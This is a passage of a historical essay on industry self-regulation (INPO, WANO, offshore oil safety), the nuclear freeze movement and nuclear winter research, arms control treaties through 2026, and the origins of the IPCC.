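INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some members work for INPO and others are on loan from other plants, so a shift supervisor from one company may spend two weeks watching the shift supervisors of another. The team observes control-room crews and maintenance jobs, reads the logs and interviews staff. It compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, which is more demanding than the law. At the end, the team discusses the faults it found with the plant's managers, who have to explain how they will correct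 them. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO keeps the reports and ratings confidential, but once a year the companies' chief executives meet in private and INPO's head shows them how the plants compare. A chief executive with a poor plant has to sit among people he knows while they look at his result, and they have good reason to be annoyed because his plant endangers their business. Chief executives also control INPO. According to a description in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its board consists of twelve chief executives and two company presidents, elected by the members every year.

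Insurance adds financial pressure. The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers plant damage, decontamination and the cost of interrupted supply, according to INPO's *Our Partners*. Owners must belong to INPO to get this insurance, and INPO's ratings affect their premiums. If one plant has an expensive accident, the other owners help pay for it.

INPO assesses, advises and inspects, but it has little power to bind companies. It cannot fine them or close their reactors, as the NRC can, though a company that ignores INPO may have to deal with the NRC instead.

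### Peach Bottom, 1987

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant farther down the Susquehanna, showed both INPO's influence and its limits. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and managers at its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had promised improvements but delivered little. In March 1987 the NRC heard that operators were sleeping on duty. It investigated, found that they also played video games in the control room, and on 31 March ordered the company to shut both reactors.

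The company's recovery plan dealt mainly with the operators, but INPO thought management was at fault. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a letter saying so and calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Within months the company's chief executive and president had both left. The NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in 1989, more than two years after the shutdown.

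It is rare for a trade body to help bring down the head of one of its own members, and INPO's admirers treat this case as a triumph of peer pressure. But INPO's private criticism had not been enough for years. By the time Pate's letter had its effect, the NRC's actions had already left the plant closed, losing money and in the newspapers. INPO did add a judgement from within the industry that the managers themselves were the problem, which the NRC would have found hard to supply. It seems doubtful that the company would have acted on that judgement if its reactors had still been running.

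### The record, and who deserves the credit

American plants improved greatly after 1979 on all the usual measures. In 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, but by the late 1990s many went a whole year without doing so. The NRC reported 16 "significant events", those that seriously reduce the margin of safety, in 1993. That was about one for every seven reactors, down from roughly two per reactor in the mid-1980s. Plants also produced more electricity. Their capacity factor, which is their output as a share of what they would generate at full power all year, rose from below 60 per cent around 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. It was 92.7 per cent in 2025, according to slides from the Washington Public Ports Association (2026).

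Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) attributes much of the improvement to INPO and calls self-regulation a surprising success. It describes "communitarian regulation", in which companies develop a shared sense of what a responsible operator does and press the laggards to live up to it. This approach suits the problem the Kemeny Commission identified, because an inspector can enforce a rule about valves more easily than a questioning attitude.

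There are at least three other explanations. The first is regulation by the NRC, which issued a long list of new requirements after the accident for control rooms, training, instruments and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. These changes came during the same years as INPO's visits. Every American nuclear company had joined INPO, so there were no plants overseen only by the NRC to use as a comparison.

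Experience must have helped too. In 1979 the United States had 72 operating reactors and another 92 with construction permits, so much of the industry consisted of new reactors and people learning to run them. Some weaker plants later closed, which raises average performance even if no plant improves. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in the mid-1990s to 94 now.

The third explanation is competition. From the mid-1990s many states opened their electricity markets, and owners who had been able to pass costs on to captive customers now lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. This fits the rise in capacity factor, which was fastest in the 1990s. It can't explain the fall in sudden shutdowns, because most of that fall came in the 1980s, before the markets opened. The fall in shutdowns is the best evidence that INPO and the NRC together had an effect, though it doesn't show which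 mattered more.

### Secrecy and the hole at Davis-Besse

Some critics deny that the plants were properly regulated at all. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1990s report from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to pressure and left the industry to regulate itself. POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not made, some of them for problems that the NRC had declared "resolved" as far back as 1978. The NRC could call a problem resolved once it had approved a solution, whether or not anyone had carried it out.

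POGO also objects that the operators, rather than the NRC, first discovered all 16 significant events of 1993. This is weaker evidence, because people who work in a plant day and night ought to notice trouble before a visiting inspector does, and INPO exists partly to make sure they do. The count also leaves out problems that operators miss or play down, which are the greater danger.

At a 1998 hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut said that his state's four reactors had gone from among the best run in the country to the NRC's list of the most troubled plants, and that all four had been shut (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight*, 1999). He also cited congressional auditors who in 1997 had found cases in which the NRC failed to make companies fix known faults promptly. Inspectors from both the NRC and the industry had been visiting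 the reactors while the plants' performance declined.

The worst case was Davis-Besse, the plant where a warning in 1977 had not been passed on. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the owner to shut down the reactor and check the lid of its vessel for cracks like those other plants had begun to find. The owner asked to keep running until the next refuelling, and the NRC agreed to a delay of several weeks. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water. The acid had been corroding the steel for years, during which INPO and the NRC had visited repeatedly. The owner later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC about its earlier inspections.

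Davis-Besse had looked healthy by the industry's usual measures. It rarely shut down unexpectedly and produced plenty of electricity, partly because its managers put off the kind of inspection that would have revealed the hole. These measures can therefore improve for a time while a plant becomes more dangerous.

INPO's secrecy makes its inspections harder for outsiders to judge. Defenders say, plausibly, that staff would stop speaking frankly if their words might end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. In 1992, after the campaign group Public Citizen sued to see INPO reports that the NRC had received voluntarily, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. But because the ratings are confidential, only INPO and its members can check whether the plants with poor marks were the ones that later had trouble, which would be the most direct test of the inspections.

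INPO has lasted well over ten years, and people still use it for its purpose. INPO and the NRC jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the American submission under an international safety treaty. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) mentions that the NRC's chairman appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025.

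However, the regulator that backs INPO is changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, welcomed his call for quick action. An NRC document on inspections describes cutting the number of security procedures from 11 to 6 and doing most checks of emergency planning remotely. Some of the old procedures may well have been useless, as the Kemeny Commission would have suspected. But if the NRC also becomes less willing to close a plant, as it closed Peach Bottom, INPO will lose much of its leverage.

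### The world association and the oil companies

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 gave nuclear companies everywhere the fear American ones had felt in 1979. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Iron Curtain met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which arranges peer visits and shares news of accidents. One of its regional centres, in Atlanta, works closely with INPO. INPO's *Learn About Us* lists the two organisations' members as companies in North America, China, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

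The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) adopted the plant visits used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but it could not as easily reproduce the pressure on companies to do well in them. Its members answer to dozens of national regulators, some of them weak, and have no common insurer that charges more for a poor rating. For years the visits were voluntary and could be far apart. The Tokyo Electric Power Company belonged to WANO when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. The company had failed to act on warnings that such a wave was possible. WANO's members then agreed to visits at least every four years, and Japanese companies set up a stricter body of their own. WANO has lasted, but the evidence that it improves safety is much weaker than the evidence for INPO.

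INPO has also inspired proposals for other industries, including AI, and oil companies have come closest to following one. In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* rig killed eleven workers and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The following January a presidential commission recommended that the companies create a safety body modelled on INPO. The commission warned them not to put this body under the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group, because a lobbyist for the industry could not credibly inspect it. Two months later the Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

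The Center sets standards for managing safety and approves the outside auditors who check whether companies meet them. Federal regulators require these audits. But not every offshore company belongs to the Center, and it publishes its members' safety data only as combined figures, so no company faces embarrassment over its own record. Large oil companies such as BP also largely insure themselves, so they pay more for their own disasters than for each other's.

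Oil companies had some reason to fear each other's mistakes, since the government stopped deepwater drilling for months after the spill, even for careful companies. But they compete for the same oilfields and guard their techniques. In 1979 American power companies had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing another company's engineer how they ran a reactor. They also could not move to another country if the public turned against nuclear power, whereas an oil company shut out of the Gulf could drill off Brazil or West Africa.

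## The nuclear freeze movement and the nuclear winter warning

In December 1979, a defence researcher named Randall Forsberg began drafting a demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop building nuclear weapons. The campaign for this "freeze" became by far the largest popular movement in any of the six alarms, but it never won a freeze. In 1987 the two governments did agree to scrap a whole class of missiles, though historians still disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

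### A demand that applied to both sides

Forsberg had entered the field by accident in 1968, as a typist at a new peace research institute in Stockholm. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, she described the American peace groups of the late 1970s as small, weak and divided. Some opposed one particular weapon, while others wanted complete disarmament. She told a conference of 600 activists that a demand between these could create a national movement if it applied to the Soviet Union too. Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry them. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she said the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

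The plans of 1946 had failed partly because each step left one country exposed while it waited for the other. A freeze had only one step, which both countries would take together. Their arsenals were roughly equal by 1980, so neither would obviously lose by stopping. Supporters did not have to agree on how far to disarm later. Forsberg also thought warnings about nuclear war made people despair unless they had something definite to work for.

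Forsberg also argued, in her Scientific American article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one. If a treaty allowed a factory to make fifty missiles a year, somebody would have to count them, whereas under a complete halt a single new missile would prove a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had reasoned the same way about uranium mines. Forsberg made an exception for ageing weapons, which some plants would maintain under special safeguards.

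Satellites could monitor missile silos and shipyards, and seismographs could detect most nuclear tests. Warhead production was harder to monitor because workers could assemble warheads indoors. The Texas Observer (1982) found experts divided on this point. Steven Baker, an arms control specialist at the University of Texas, doubted that anyone could verify a halt in warhead production.

Opponents also denied that the two sides were equal everywhere. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, since the late 1970s, and the American missiles meant to counter it would not arrive until the end of 1983. A freeze in 1982 would have left hundreds of Soviet missiles in place with no equivalent on the other side. This objection was sound, and it mattered politically because polls showed that people who liked the freeze did not want to lock in a Soviet advantage.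 *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, dismissed the freeze as "a false answer" to real problems.

### How big the movement became

Activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, before the national organisers thought they were ready. It won in 59 of 62 towns, some of which voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. Randy Kehler, a local organiser, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987* that a ballot question gave canvassers a reason to knock on doors. People who might have ignored a leaflet wanted to know what they would be voting on.

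The national press paid almost no attention to the freeze movement until early 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in Congress. By then, officials in Reagan's administration had alarmed many people by talking about surviving, or even winning, a nuclear war. One of them had told a reporter that Americans could protect themselves by digging a hole, covering it with a door and shoveling enough dirt on top.

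On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in the country's history. Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, adds in his sympathetic account, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, that campaigners collected more than 2.3 million signatures and that about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze that autumn. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 per cent of respondents favoured the freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

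| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 for the freeze |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 for |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Lost by two votes |
| Autumn 1982 | Ten states | Nine for |
| 4 May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside, 58 to 40 |
| 5 October 1984 | Senate | Set aside, 55 to 42 |

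The freeze resolution that the House passed in May 1983 was a limited victory for the movement. According to the summary in *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, on the congressional vote database Voteview, the final text called on negotiators to pursue a freeze, but it would not stop the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons before it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Three weeks later the House voted for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Forsberg recalled that this "tore up" the movement, because many members had supported both the freeze and the missile.

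The Senate never passed even a weak version of the freeze. Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* records the motion that killed Kennedy's amendment in October 1983, and Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* shows that he tried again a year later by attaching the freeze to a bill on the national debt. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) called the first defeat "a major victory" for Reagan. The same night, senators signalled support for Reagan's alternative, a "build-down" in which each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones.

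Reagan's staff had worked hard for this result. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser in 1983, told Wittner that he had chaired a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies and sent its members around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that Moscow was directing or manipulating it.

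### What smoke would do to the weather

On the day the Senate set the freeze aside, scientists opened a conference in Washington on what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Carl Sagan, an astronomer known to millions of Americans from television, had published a popular article on the subject the day before. For decades, planners had estimated deaths from blast, fire and fallout. In 1982, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated the smoke from forests set alight by a nuclear war and found that it might block most of the sunlight at noon.

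City fires are worse than forest fires because plastics, fuel oil and asphalt produce blacker smoke. The predicted effect works as follows.

1. Explosions start fires across whole cities. If the fires merge, they draw in air from every side and drive a column of smoke upwards.
2. Black soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it. The warm air then rises and carries the soot higher.
3. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, which begins about ten to fifteen kilometres up, is above the rain and can stay for years.
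4. The sunlight now heats the soot layer rather than the ground. Heat from the ground can still escape to space fairly easily, because soot blocks it much less, so the surface cools.
5. Crops fail from cold, lack of light and lack of rain.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan published the first detailed estimate of how nuclear war would affect the climate in *Science* in December 1983. The paper is known as TTAPS, after their initials. They adapted models they had used for volcanic eruptions and ran them on dozens of imaginary wars. In the main case, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it on cities and industry, which produced some 225 million tonnes of smoke. Light at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. The average temperature over land fell from 13°C to about −23°C within three weeks and took months to recover. A 100-megaton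 attack on city centres alone caused almost as much cooling, because cities supply most of the soot.

The one-dimensional model treated the Earth as a single column of air above dry land, with no oceans, winds or seasons. Oceans hold so much heat that real coasts would cool much less than the model predicted. Turco and his colleagues acknowledged this and estimated that the true cooling might be about 30 per cent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 per cent smaller near coasts. Newspapers mostly printed the larger, unadjusted figures.

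Sagan argued that if a few hundred to a couple of thousand warheads could cause a nuclear winter, the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their arsenals below that level. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible but concluded that the United States needed the weapons it was already planning, together with missile defence. Because the finding could support either policy, it did not settle the argument over the freeze.

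### The reviews and the smaller estimate

The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) organised the broadest review. Some 300 scientists from about 30 countries, including the Soviet Union, took part, and they reported in 1985. They focused more on food than on the exact temperature. Rice may form no grain if the weather is a few degrees too cold at the wrong stage of growth, and many countries stored only a few months' supply of grain. The reviewers concluded that hunger could kill more people than the bombs, including many in countries that no one had attacked.

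In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published a less severe assessment in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included oceans, winds, and rain that washed out some of the smoke. For a war in July, it gave an average cooling of roughly 10 to 15°C over northern land, which was less than half the TTAPS figure and did not last as long. They compared the result to autumn rather than winter, and gave the original apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability". They also found no sharp threshold for the climate effects, which undermined Sagan's reason for choosing a particular number of warheads.

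This only partly refuted TTAPS, though critics treated it as a full refutation. Thompson and Schneider knew that a 10°C drop in July would still ruin a harvest. Sagan damaged his own case more in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could disrupt farming across South Asia. Most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain and wind removed it, and the cooling was confined to the Gulf region.

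### The science now

Later models have again predicted more severe effects. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Much of the northern hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer, and the cold lasted for years rather than months, because the soot rose well into the stratosphere. A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that such a war could starve more than five billion people.

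Both results depend on the figure of 150 million tonnes of soot, which is an input to the climate models. The soot estimates come from separate calculations of how much material there is to burn and how much of it would become smoke that reaches the stratosphere. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945 but Nagasaki did not, and nobody has seen a modern city of concrete and glass burn after a nuclear attack. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos modelled the fire itself for a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to change the climate much. Scientists who had predicted a larger effect replied that the group had assumed too little fuel.

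Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite measurements showing that smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 kept rising after it entered the stratosphere. This confirms that sunlight can lift soot, but it does not establish how much soot a burning city would produce.

At Congress's request, the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* on 25 June 2025. The study considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, and followed each from fuel and fire to soot, climate and food, but left out radioactive fallout. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage and recommended that government agencies simulate the same wars with different models and compare the results. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*,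 committee members urged researchers to study the whole "realm of possible outcomes" and not mainly the extreme cases.

The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* summarizes the debate in its subtitle, *Scientists Are Divided*. Scientists agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would cause a disaster, but disagree about how much a given war would put there. This uncertainty should not reassure anyone planning a war, because severe results remain possible.

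The United Nations has started its own review. In December 2024, 144 countries voted in the General Assembly to create an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, regrets that Britain voted against it, along with France and Russia. The panel's task includes studying fallout, public health and the world economy as well as climate, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Its 21 members have seven working groups and meet every three months, and they consulted governments and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026, as Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes. The panel's report is due in 2027.

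One of them, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, has already told reporters that the panel will show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. No published climate model shows that, and governments that opposed the panel could use the remark to dismiss its findings.

The United Nations last carried out a study like this in 1988. That year governments founded the IPCC, a permanent panel on climate change, but they set up no such body for nuclear winter. The subject has depended on one-off reports and a small number of researchers, many of whom have worked on it since the 1980s or trained with people who did.

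### How the campaign faded

The freeze campaign lost momentum during 1984. Forsberg thought Reagan had taken over its two strongest appeals. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight, and presented it as a way to escape the fear of nuclear war. In January 1984 he began to speak warmly of arms talks. Forsberg believed Reagan had proposed the defence plan only because the movement was still growing. She probably overstated the movement's influence, since missile defence had interested Reagan before he became president, but the plan did give worried voters an alternative to the freeze.

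Reagan then won 49 of 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Forsberg blamed the Democrats, who had put the freeze in their platform but listened to advisers who considered it unworkable, and never made it a main issue. A bolder campaign on one issue is unlikely to have overturned a landslide. Many Americans saw no conflict between supporting the freeze and supporting Reagan, and had been voting for both since 1980.

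The House resolution also helped weaken the movement. Volunteers had spent three years working for a vote in Congress, but after they won it the weapons programmes went on as before. Press coverage fell quickly after 1983. Downs would have expected the activists to become discouraged, though the cost of a freeze discouraged them less than learning that no vote in Congress could make the president negotiate one.

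In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, a group founded thirty years earlier in response to fallout, and the combined organisation took the name Peace Action in 1993. It has lasted, and still lobbies and has local branches, but it has much the same limits as the atomic scientists' Federation. Forsberg also noted that the country had only a few hundred local peace groups in the late 1970s, while her institute's 1986 directory listed 5,000. She expected these groups to supply the next wave of protest, but the United States has not had an anti-nuclear movement of comparable size since.

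### Did the protesters produce the INF Treaty?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors from each side watched missiles being cut up and crushed, and some lived beside the other side's factory gates, an arrangement the Soviet government would not have considered in 1946.

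Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, arguing that protesters and Gorbachev together limited Reagan's options. By April 1982 Reagan was saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he startled his secretary of state, George Shultz, by wondering aloud whether he should propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

*Peace through strength* (Peterson, 2011) warns that both Reagan historians and former members of the movement have a stake in how its history is told. Historians of Reagan tend to play the movement down, and former members have written much of its history. Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Some of Wittner's claims do go too far. He states that the two powers had stopped developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, but the US Navy was then putting a new missile, the Trident D5, on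 its submarines.

The treaty began as the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s. According to the Wilson Center's account of a talk by Wittner, he linked this offer to public opposition, and two former officials who commented on the talk accepted his broad argument but not all of it. But American protesters can hardly have caused the offer, because by Forsberg's own account the national press had not yet noticed them when Reagan made it.

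Europeans had more influence. In December 1979, NATO decided to answer the SS-20 with new missiles while also offering talks, and the decision gave rise to a European peace movement, according to the Wilson Center. European governments needed the talks to persuade their voters to accept the missiles. Reagan later recalled, in a passage History News Network quotes, that his first secretary of state wanted to negotiate soon partly because of opinion in West Germany and elsewhere. In May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Reagan committed himself to both the missiles and the talks.

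Protest in Europe probably did much to bring the Americans into negotiations, but it did less to shape the talks themselves. Several of Reagan's officials liked the zero option because they expected the Soviets to reject it, and the Soviets did. In November 1983, while crowds protested in several European capitals, the first American missiles arrived and the Soviet negotiators walked out. If public pressure alone could have produced a treaty, it would most likely have done so then.

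Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and his decisions explain the timing much better. He first refused any deal on missiles in Europe unless Reagan limited missile defence. In February 1987 he dropped that condition, and the two governments finished the treaty within ten months. By then the freeze campaign had almost vanished from the news.

Wittner replies that Gorbachev had learned from the Western protesters. Gorbachev told the *Washington Post* in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations and of doctors and scientists. Years later he called the research on nuclear winter a stimulus to act. He may have meant both statements, but he was speaking to Western audiences whose sympathy he wanted, and he had strong reasons of his own to end the arms race, including an economy that could not support it.

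The new Pershing II missiles themselves must have mattered too. They could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about ten minutes, and Gorbachev needed something in return for giving up the SS-20s. If the protesters had succeeded in stopping the Pershings from arriving, or if both countries had frozen their arsenals in 1982, the Soviet Union would have kept its missiles and had much less reason to trade them.

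Reagan's part in the INF Treaty is easy to underrate. Other presidents had received Soviet offers and not pursued them, but he disliked nuclear weapons more than most of his advisers did. Most of the conservatives who would have attacked a Democrat for the same treaty supported him, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

The European protesters can fairly claim credit for the start of the talks, and the American movement helped make arms control respectable again in Washington. But neither can take credit for the treaty as the atomic scientists could for civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, because the treaty depended on weapons both movements opposed and on a Soviet leader nobody had foreseen.

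### The end of the limits

The treaty stayed in force for 31 years, well past the ten-year test. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side had inspectors in place who could settle the dispute when the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy missiles the treaty had banned, then dropped the promise in August 2025.

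New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Presidents Obama and Medvedev had signed it in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections, though these had stopped in 2020. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant mentions no such deal, and reports that the two countries have no treaties, tacit arrangements or negotiations on the size of their arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. A few older agreements survive, such as a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental war, but they do not limit weapons.

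Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington showed no interest, because the Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China, which is enlarging its arsenal. Russia wants British and French weapons to count as well. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in September 2026 that talks should have begun "yesterday". VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that on 19 October Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China in November.

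Forsberg predicted in 1987 that no American president would ever again think he could do without arms control talks. In 2025 the Arms Control Association's *Civil Society Leaders Issue "New Call to Halt and Reverse the Arms Race"* announced an appeal modelled on hers from more than two dozen campaigners, former officials and academics. The new appeal is addressed to every nuclear power rather than just two. That is fairer, but it loses the simplicity that made the original so easy to support, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and would be agreeing to stay in third place.

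## The summer of 1988 and the founding of the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988, five months after James Hansen's Senate testimony. Officials had agreed on the idea in 1987, so despite the timing, the panel was not a quick response to the hot summer of 1988. Alarm about nuclear winter never led to a permanent body of this kind.

### Villach and the six advisers

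Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas lets sunlight through but holds back some of the heat that the ground gives off. Scientists had known about this greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century. In October 1985 a group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would probably bring a larger rise in temperature than any in human history. They wanted scientists and policymakers to start working out how to respond.

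*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces what happened to that advice. In July 1986 the meeting's three sponsors, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific unions, each appointed two experts to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of the six, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to any government, and one observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

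A foundation paid for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed limiting global warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that the science could support a single global limit, and points out that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement. The advisory group met for the last time in 1990.

### Why the ozone treaty could bind

Campaigners for a climate treaty already had a model in the agreements to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised little more than to cooperate on research. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve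 their use of the main CFCs by 1999, with ten extra years for developing countries.

The Montreal Protocol could impose binding cuts partly because few companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. The same companies could hope to sell the substitutes, which cost more, and a legal limit on CFCs would create customers for them. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, so countries gained little by refusing to join.

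Members could revise the first target, so it did not have to be right. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The new limits then bound all members, even if their parliaments had not ratified them.

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, wanted to repeat this success with climate change. Agrawala thinks the evidence for warming in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention. But no group of influential governments was pressing for a climate treaty. A serious treaty would affect how every country produced its energy, and coal and oil were harder to replace than the gas in spray cans.

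### What Hansen told the Senate

By June 1988 drought had spread across much of the United States, and barges were running aground on the Mississippi. On 23 June, during a heat wave in Washington, Hansen testified to the Senate's energy committee (Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*).

- The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time in about a century of measurements.
- The warming was now large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence".
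- In his computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already strong enough to make extremes such as summer heat waves more likely.

Hansen's famous figure of 99 per cent was his confidence that the warming was a real trend, not his confidence about its cause. The world had warmed by about 0.4°C compared with the average for 1950 to 1980, and he put the probability of that much warming by chance at about 1 per cent. For the cause, he relied on how well the measurements matched his models. For example, the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, as expected from the greenhouse effect. He told the senators that such signs were "at best just beginning to emerge".

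News reports conflated these points. The Daily Herald wrote that Hansen saw only a 1 per cent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Craig (2008), in Columbia University's magazine, still described him as 99 per cent certain that pollution was causing droughts and heat waves. But Hansen had said that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". He estimated instead that Washington's chance of a hot summer, defined as one that would have ranked in the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, would rise from 33 per cent to between 55 and 70 per cent in the 1990s.

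Within weeks, according to Craig, members of Congress had sponsored several bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, had promised to mobilise other countries. None of the bills became law.

### The Toronto target and the UN resolution

Four days after Hansen's testimony, more than 300 scientists, officials and ministers from 46 countries met in Toronto. The heat helped draw attention to the conference, but Environment Canada's *AES Organizes "Conference of Conferences"* describes two years of planning. The final statement, which Canada circulated at the UN as *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), compared the possible consequences of atmospheric pollution with those of nuclear war.

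The conference called for carbon dioxide emissions to be cut by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005, as a first global goal. About half the cut would come from using energy more efficiently and the rest from changing energy sources. Participants also wanted a framework treaty and a fund that rich countries would pay for partly with a levy on their fossil fuels. They estimated that stabilising carbon dioxide levels in the air would require cuts of more than 50 per cent, so they knew the target was modest. A small group of energy experts had worked out the 20 per cent target, according to Agrawala, and no government had to accept it.

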